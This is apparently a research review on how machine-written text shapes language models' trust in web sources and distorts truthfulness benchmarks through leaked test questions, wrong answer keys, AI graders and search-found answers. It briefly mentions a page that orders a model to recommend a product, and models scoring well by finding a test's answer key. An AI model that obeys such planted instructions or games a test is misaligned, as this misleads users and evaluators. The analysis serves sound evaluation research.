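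This suggests that some models could make better judgements if a search tool placed each publisher's record beside its claim, along with a rule for using the record. However, the experiment supplied those records, and hardly any website has one.

### Whether models prefer machine text

If models gave more weight to machine-written pages than to human-written pages with the same content, machine text would have an unfair advantage in their answers. An early study, *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), seemed to find a strong preference for machine text. It paired each question with two passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a language model, and only one of the two led to the right answer. When only the Wikipedia passage was right, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models answered correctly 15% to 22% of the time.

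But the machine-written passages were also complete and used more of the question's wording, while the retrieval system had cut the Wikipedia passages to about 100 words, sometimes in mid-sentence. When the researchers cut the machine-written passages in the same way, the preference for them shrank. Among answers that matched either passage, the share that followed the machine-written one fell from 88% to 74% for GPT-3.5 and from 80% to 61% for Llama 2 13B. The preference was also stronger when the machine-written passage was much more similar to the question, which may explain part of the preference that remained.

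In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B reword human-written passages without changing the facts. Both models rated the machine-written versions higher for general quality. When asked how suitable each passage was for answering a particular question, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference, but Llama 2 still rated the machine-written versions higher, by about half a point out of five on one dataset and 0.2 on the other. The title's claim of no bias in retrieval-augmented generation therefore doesn't hold for Llama 2's ratings. However, when the models answered questions from two passages, the researchers found no overall preference for a model's own text.

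A newer test supports the same conclusion. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four models Wikipedia pages in 14 forms, including paraphrases and summaries by other language models. Across 2,391 questions, accuracy depended mainly on whether the text still contained the answer. Machine-written versions had no general advantage over extracts selected by simpler programs. However, the experiment did not test which of two contradictory pages a model would believe.

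Models strongly prefer machine-written text in matters of taste. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between a human-written and a machine-written description of the same product, research paper or film. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

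Żatuchin tested whether each model favoured its own writing beyond this shared preference. The estimated extra preference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is no clear evidence of an effect. The experiment could reliably detect only an extra preference of about 3.4 points or more. The preference for machine text matters for product recommendations, but choosing the better sales pitch is a different task from deciding which factual claim is true.

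Together, the studies give little reason to think that models put more weight on a factual claim because a machine wrote it, when the content is the same. Models may still favor machine-written pages because those pages answer the question more directly, as may have happened in Druck and Smith's simulations.

The search model that selects documents for a language model can itself favour human or machine text. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), a search model called Contriever strongly favoured human text after fine-tuning on human passages, and machine text after fine-tuning on machine-written versions of the same collection. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that ordinary training examples can also create a preference for machine text. The passages marked as relevant tend to be more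 predictable and use rarer words than irrelevant ones, and machine text shares both features. Developers can therefore create this preference by accident, and may be able to reduce it by choosing different training examples.

### What an AI label does

Labels seem to have the opposite effect from style. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites a study in which both people and language models trusted the same content more when its label named a human author rather than an AI. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels biased people's judgements of faulty arguments more than models'. Both results come from ratings of single texts, so they don't show how much a label would change a model's answer when two pages disagree.

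A developer can also build a penalty into the search system. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* multiplies each page's search score by 0.95 if the page is peer-reviewed, 0.40 if it is user-generated, 0.35 if its type is unknown and 0.30 if it is AI-generated. The paper presents these values as assumptions, not measurements. With them, a page labelled as AI-generated would need an original search score more than three times that of a peer-reviewed page to rank equally. It would also rank below an identical page whose type was not disclosed.

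### What developers tell their models

Some developers publish rules for how their models should treat what they read. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to treat instructions in web pages, files and tool outputs as information by default, not as commands. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule. It also tells Claude to be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites, but allows it to trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault.

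The rule about instructions protects users from a page that orders the model to recommend a product. It doesn't help with a page that falsely states that the product won a safety test, because that statement is already information. The model has to judge whether the website is reliable and then act on that judgement. A written principle may not be enough to make it do so, since the models in the SMeL Test were explicitly instructed to disregard untrustworthy sources and often used those sources anyway. But the experiment gave that instruction in a prompt. Developers can also train models to follow their rules, so the experiment doesn't directly test how well their published documents work.

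## How machine text changes tests of truthfulness

People often compare test scores when choosing a language model, and developers use the same scores to decide whether a change has helped. Machine text can raise or lower those scores without changing how truthful a model is. Most of the usual tests also barely measure whether a model trusts the right sources.

### What the main tests measure

TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, uses about 800 questions to check whether models repeat common misconceptions. One asks whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, where only importing and selling gum are illegal. Models now do fairly well on such questions. In experiments for *ConflictScore*, four models that read ten search results per question chose the correct answer from two options 81% to 85% of the time. A wrong answer suggests that a model has learned a common error, but it doesn't show which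 source the error came from.

**Recalling facts and admitting ignorance.** Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software. The model can't search, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of each, then

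$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out right answers. A model that gives 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 refusals has a rate of 25% (10 wrong answers out of 40 wrong answers and refusals), although only 14% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The next month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

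Knowing more and guessing less are therefore separate abilities. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its rate of 11% means it answered about 5% of all the questions wrong. Opus 5.5 had an index of 48. If the updated test still uses the formulas above, Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It knew more than Carbon but made nearly four times as many errors.

Neither figure measures how much a model trusts its sources. If a model gives 1931 as the opening year of a bridge that opened in 1932, the test counts the error as a hallucination, whether the model invented the year or learned it from a hundred travel pages.

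Other tests let the model look things up. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes one that draws on Wikipedia and web search and keeps some of its questions private. Google's own model ranked first. The score alone doesn't show whether a wrong answer arose because the model relied on a bad page, the search found no good one, or the model misread a good page or answered from memory instead.

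To detect misplaced trust, a tester has to know which documents the model read and which of them were reliable. The tester knows both in the SMeL Test and the experiments with impossible statistics, but published comparisons of models use these much less often than tests of recall.

### Leaked questions

Test questions leak when someone publishes them, usually with the answers, on a page that later enters a training corpus. A model can then do well by remembering the page. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found an educational website that had published many of MMLU's electrical engineering exam questions with answers and explanations. The site's text is in the DCLM corpus, which the developers of the open model OLMo-2 used for training.

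Quality classifiers can make leakage of test questions worse. In October 2025, Godey and colleagues tested this by hiding 35 test questions, each in its own document with its solution, among 99,965 ordinary web documents from FineWeb. Fifteen questions came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school maths problems) and ten from GPQA (difficult science questions). Four classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents.

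DCLM's classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in its top 5%. A filter that kept only the top 5% would keep all of these questions but only one in 20 documents overall, so the questions would be 20 times as common in the filtered corpus. DCLM keeps the top 10%, which would make them 10 times as common. Both factors are calculated from the ranks, and Godey and colleagues did not measure leakage before and after filtering a real corpus.

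Machine text partly explains this, because a solved exam question looks much like the synthetic instructions and answers used to train DCLM's classifier. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the test questions fairly high. The classifier that Godey and colleagues built for their own models, which used a broader definition of quality, did not rank them noticeably higher than other text.

Real corpora differ in the expected direction. Godey and colleagues found the exact text of 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo-2's training data, compared with 1% for OLMo-1, whose developers used a different classifier. These are rough estimates. The search matched only the questions, so it counted some generic ones ("Which of the following statements is true?") that may never have leaked. It also missed leaked questions with different formatting.

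Leakage seems to have a modest effect on scores. Ten models scored 3.8 to 8.5 percentage points higher on the matched questions than on the others. OLMo-2's gap was 6.2 points. Even if leakage explains that whole gap, it added only about 1.5 points to the model's total score, because it affected about a quarter of the questions. Models trained on other data had similar gaps, either because they had seen the same pages or because the matched questions were easier.

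Developers have little reason to prevent test questions from leaking into training data. Godey and colleagues decided not to remove them from theirs, since they would be competing with models whose developers might have left them in. They also deliberately trained one version on test sets, which made up as much as 75% of its final training mix. It did only moderately better than comparable open models, so even heavy leakage doesn't guarantee a high score.

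Rewriting makes leaked test questions harder to find. If a developer uses a language model to turn web pages into questions and answers, a leaked question can enter the corpus in new words, and a search for the original text will miss it.

The usual defence is to keep test questions private. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) added more private test sets to its overall ranking of models and gave them more weight, to stop developers gaming the ranking. But outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes.

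### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in answer keys are common enough to matter. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who gave 5,406 multiple-choice questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They found 63 wrong keys, about 1.2% of the questions. MMLU is older than ChatGPT, so machine text probably didn't cause these errors, and the figure is better treated as a baseline for human error.

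Other tests may be worse. *ConflictScore* checked 50 cases in which Gemini 3.5 Flash had disagreed with the labels in the paper's collection of conflicting documents. In 28 of them, the label was wrong, unclear or out of date.

Selecting hard questions increases the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 2% of 10,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and models answer 80% of the others correctly. If a tester keeps only the questions that the models miss, the test will contain 1,960 sound questions and nearly all of the 200 faulty ones. More than 9% of its questions will then have a wrong key. Jackson and colleagues also tried their questions on models from several companies to make sure the test was hard enough, so they depend on human reviewers to catch wrong keys.

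Errors in a test's answer key matter most for models that give few wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 2% of the questions in AA-Omniscience incorrectly. If the key were wrong for 1% of the questions and Argon gave the correct answers to those, about half of its apparent hallucinations would be mistakes in the test.

Machine text adds a kind of error that is harder to find. Jackson and colleagues limited this risk by having their AI agent write questions from authoritative publications. But if a less careful tester's agent took the bridge's opening year from a machine-written travel page that had it wrong, the answer key would be wrong too. Models often make the same mistakes, so the models being tested may well give the same wrong year.

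Agreement between models is a useful way to find errors in a test's answer key. In Yue and Vance's study, the answer that the models shared was right in 61 of the disputed cases. But if the key contains the same mistake that the models make, comparing them won't reveal it, because their answers match. Someone has to check those questions against the archive.

### AI graders

People can't grade thousands of written answers every time a company releases a model, so testers usually have another model do it. The grader may reward answers for sounding like a chatbot, since the models studied by Chen and colleagues and by Żatuchin preferred machine-written text when judging general quality or product descriptions.

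The risk depends on what the grader has to decide. Jackson and colleagues ask for a name, date or number and give the grader the right answer to compare against. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the grader marks 24.8 as correct, 25 as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect. Style has little influence on that comparison. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did.

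Wording can affect scores more when answers are longer. The *ConflictScore* measure uses a language model to split a report into claims and check each one against every document. It then counts the claims that some documents support and others contradict, so a lower score is better. The statement "the bridge opened in 1931 or 1932" is one claim, which both the travel site and the archive partly support. The statement "the travel site gives 1931, but the archive gives 1932" is just as balanced and more informative, but it may score worse because the grader may split it into two claims, each contradicted by one of the documents.

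This may have happened in practice. With no special instructions, 53.9% of the claims in Qwen3-32B's reports were in conflict. A short instruction to be cautious lowered this to 52.0%, but detailed rules that included naming the source of each statement raised it to 55.8%. The researchers suggest that how the grader splits claims could be responsible. Each figure is an average over only 100 reports, so the differences could also be due to chance.

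Even a slight bias in grading can change how models rank. Suppose two models each get 40% of questions wrong, one writing in fluent chatbot prose and the other in plainer language. If a grader passes 10% of the fluent wrong answers but only 4% of the plainer ones, the fluent model scores 2.4 points higher, although both answered the same share of questions correctly.

### Search tools that find the test

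A model that can search the web may find a test's answers even if they were never in its training data. Research papers often print sample questions, and other sites copy or explain them. The *ConflictScore* paper, for example, prints a question about chewing gum in Singapore with both options and the right answer. A model that searches for the question's exact words could find that page, and its answer would then show only that it can find an answer key.

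Suppose a tool finds pages that give the answers to 5% of a test's questions, and it would otherwise have answered 60% of those questions correctly. If it now answers all of them correctly, its score rises by two percentage points. The gain could grow as people publish more about the test, including machine-written explanations of its questions, so a later model could appear to improve just because its test came later.

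Testers can block sites known to host the test questions, but they can't block every copy. Checking the search history afterwards is more reliable because it shows which pages the model opened. Private questions avoid most of the problem, as long as nobody publishes them.

### Two experiments on trust in documents

*ConflictScore* also includes a small trial, from June 2026, that tested whether judging sources makes answers more truthful. The researchers had the open model gpt-oss-20b answer TruthfulQA questions from ten search results. They then told it which of its claims the documents disagreed about and asked it to answer again, which raised its accuracy from 82.60% to 85.03%. When a model also rated how trustworthy each document was before the second answer, accuracy was 85.19%.

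The extra 0.16 points is about one question on a test of this size, and rerunning the experiment could easily change more answers than that. The researchers tried it on only one model and call the work preliminary.

The test also left little room for improvement. The documents conflicted on 221 questions, and only about 21 of those answers were still wrong after the feedback about conflicts. Even perfect judgement of sources could therefore have added less than three points on these questions. The trial also doesn't show whether the ratings were good. Ratings would hardly change the score if the model misjudged the documents or if the search returned few bad ones. The result is therefore weak evidence both for and against rating sources.

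In one run of the chewing gum question, a model first gave the right answer, then changed it because four authoritative-looking pages said that chewing gum was illegal. Rating pages by how official they look would have made that mistake more likely.

In *Illusions of Confidence?* (January 2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether models still give right answers when shown misleading documents. They began with 2,000 facts that don't change over time. For each of four open models (30 to 32 billion weights each), they kept the facts that the model got right in all 30 attempts. They then added text that favoured a plausible wrong answer and attributed it to a source with low credibility (such as a friend), medium credibility (a blog) or high credibility (an academic paper or well-known news outlet).

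The text came in two forms. In one, the researchers took true statements about the right answer and replaced its name with that of the wrong answer. In the other, every statement was true but described the wrong answer, such as a long discussion of Leibniz before a question about Newton.

Xu and colleagues also measured each model's knowledge of related facts. Among the 35% of facts where this knowledge was weakest, accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 75% and 80%. Among the 35% where it was strongest, accuracy fell to between 85% and 88%. More credible sources lowered accuracy more in both groups. In a separate pilot with a different setup, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers apply the pressure.

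When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, its accuracy on the weaker group fell further, from 75% to 59%. But asking it to reconsider its first answer raised accuracy to 84%.

These results show that a model can answer a question correctly on its own and still switch to a wrong answer when a document disagrees. But every added document pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that ignored them all would have scored perfectly. Some failures with the Leibniz text may also have been due to distraction, since a model could accept everything in the text and be wrong only in its answer to the question.

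The same limitation applies to the remedy that Xu and colleagues propose. They trained a model to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. When given misleading sources, it kept 63% accuracy on newly learned facts, compared with 42% for the best alternative. They warn that this training could also make a model hold on to an error when a document corrects it, which a test with only misleading documents can't detect.

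### Selectivity

A fair test needs both sound and unsound evidence to measure selectivity, which here means the difference between how often a model relies on each.

Suppose a developer adds a warning that web pages may be unreliable, with these results:

| | No warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on sound evidence | 90% | 60% |
| Relies on unsound evidence | 70% | 40% |
| Selectivity | 20 points | 20 points |

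The model now relies less on everything it reads, so unsound pages mislead it much less often. A test with only misleading documents would show a large improvement, even though the model has become no better at telling sound pages from unsound ones.

Whether the warning helps users depends on the pages they meet. Assume that the model is wrong whenever it rejects sound evidence or accepts unsound evidence:

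| Sound pages out of 100 | Errors without the warning | Errors with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 40 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 90 | 16 | 40 |

If nine in ten pages are reliable, the warning more than doubles the number of errors. It helps only when most pages are unreliable, which may be true of a topic on which someone has planted false pages, but not of most questions.

A difference in percentage points can hide a change in how selective the model is when reliance is close to 0% or 100%. Without the warning, the model relies on sound evidence at odds of 9 to 1 and on unsound evidence at odds of 7 to 3, a ratio of about 3.9. With the warning, the ratio is 2.25, so by this measure the model has become less selective. Researchers should therefore report both rates, not just the difference.

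A useful warning would reduce reliance on unsound evidence more than reliance on sound evidence. If reliance on unsound evidence fell to 40% and reliance on sound evidence fell only to 85%, selectivity would rise from 20 to 45 points. Compared with no warning, errors would fall from 64 to 37.5 in the first row of the table and from 40 to 27.5 in the second, but would rise slightly in the third, from 16 to 17.5.

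### A test that separates the clues

On the real web, authorship, publisher and accuracy tend to vary together. If a model distrusts a machine-written page from an obscure site, an ordinary test can't show whether it reacted to the style, the site or the site's record. A better test would keep the claim the same and change one thing at a time:

1. Invent 100 facts with two possible answers, such as the opening year of a fictional bridge. Write one page for each answer. The second page stays the same throughout, as a fixed opponent.
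2. Vary the wording of the first page, using a person's version and a language model's version with the same facts and length.
3. Vary the label that says who wrote it. This has to be separate from the wording, because models may like machine style but distrust an AI label.
4. Vary the publisher between a government agency and a personal blog.
5. Vary the publisher's record, which the prompt states, between 180 and 120 correct reports out of 200.
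6. Show either one copy of the page or five.

Five changes with two settings each give 32 versions of every question, for a total of 3,200 trials. Each comparison splits the trials in half, so a shift of about 3.5 percentage points would be twice the standard error if the trials were independent. Repeating every trial with the two answers swapped would cancel any preference for a particular year.

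For this test, Bayes' rule gives the right response to each change:

| Change to the first page | Effect on the odds of its answer |
|---|---|
| Human wording to machine wording | None |
| Human label to AI label | None |
| Blog to government agency, with the same record | None |
| Record of 120 out of 200 to 180 out of 200 | Multiplied by 6 |
| One copy to five | None |

The factor of 6 is the ratio of the odds that each publisher is right, which are 9 to 1 for the stronger record and 1.5 to 1 for the weaker. The first three rows have no effect because the long record already covers what the author and type of publisher could suggest about accuracy.

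A model could pass the last row by ignoring repetition, so the test also needs five pages based on separate observations. With the weaker record, these should raise the odds from 1.5 to about 7.6 (1.5 to the fifth power). To measure selectivity, researchers would compare how often the model follows the first page when its publisher has the stronger record and when the publisher has the weaker one.

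This design avoids most of the distortions that machine text causes. Researchers can invent new facts for every round, so there are no existing answers to leak or look up. They decide which answer is true, so they don't need to take the answer key from a web page. They also don't need an AI grader, because the test is a choice between two answers.

It is also artificial, because hardly any website comes with a count of its past errors. To get closer to real use, researchers could save the pages that an AI search tool retrieves for real users' questions, then rerun each question with one page's author label, publisher or number of copies changed. They would have to check the facts by hand, which limits the number of questions, but the pages would be the ones that users' answers depend on.
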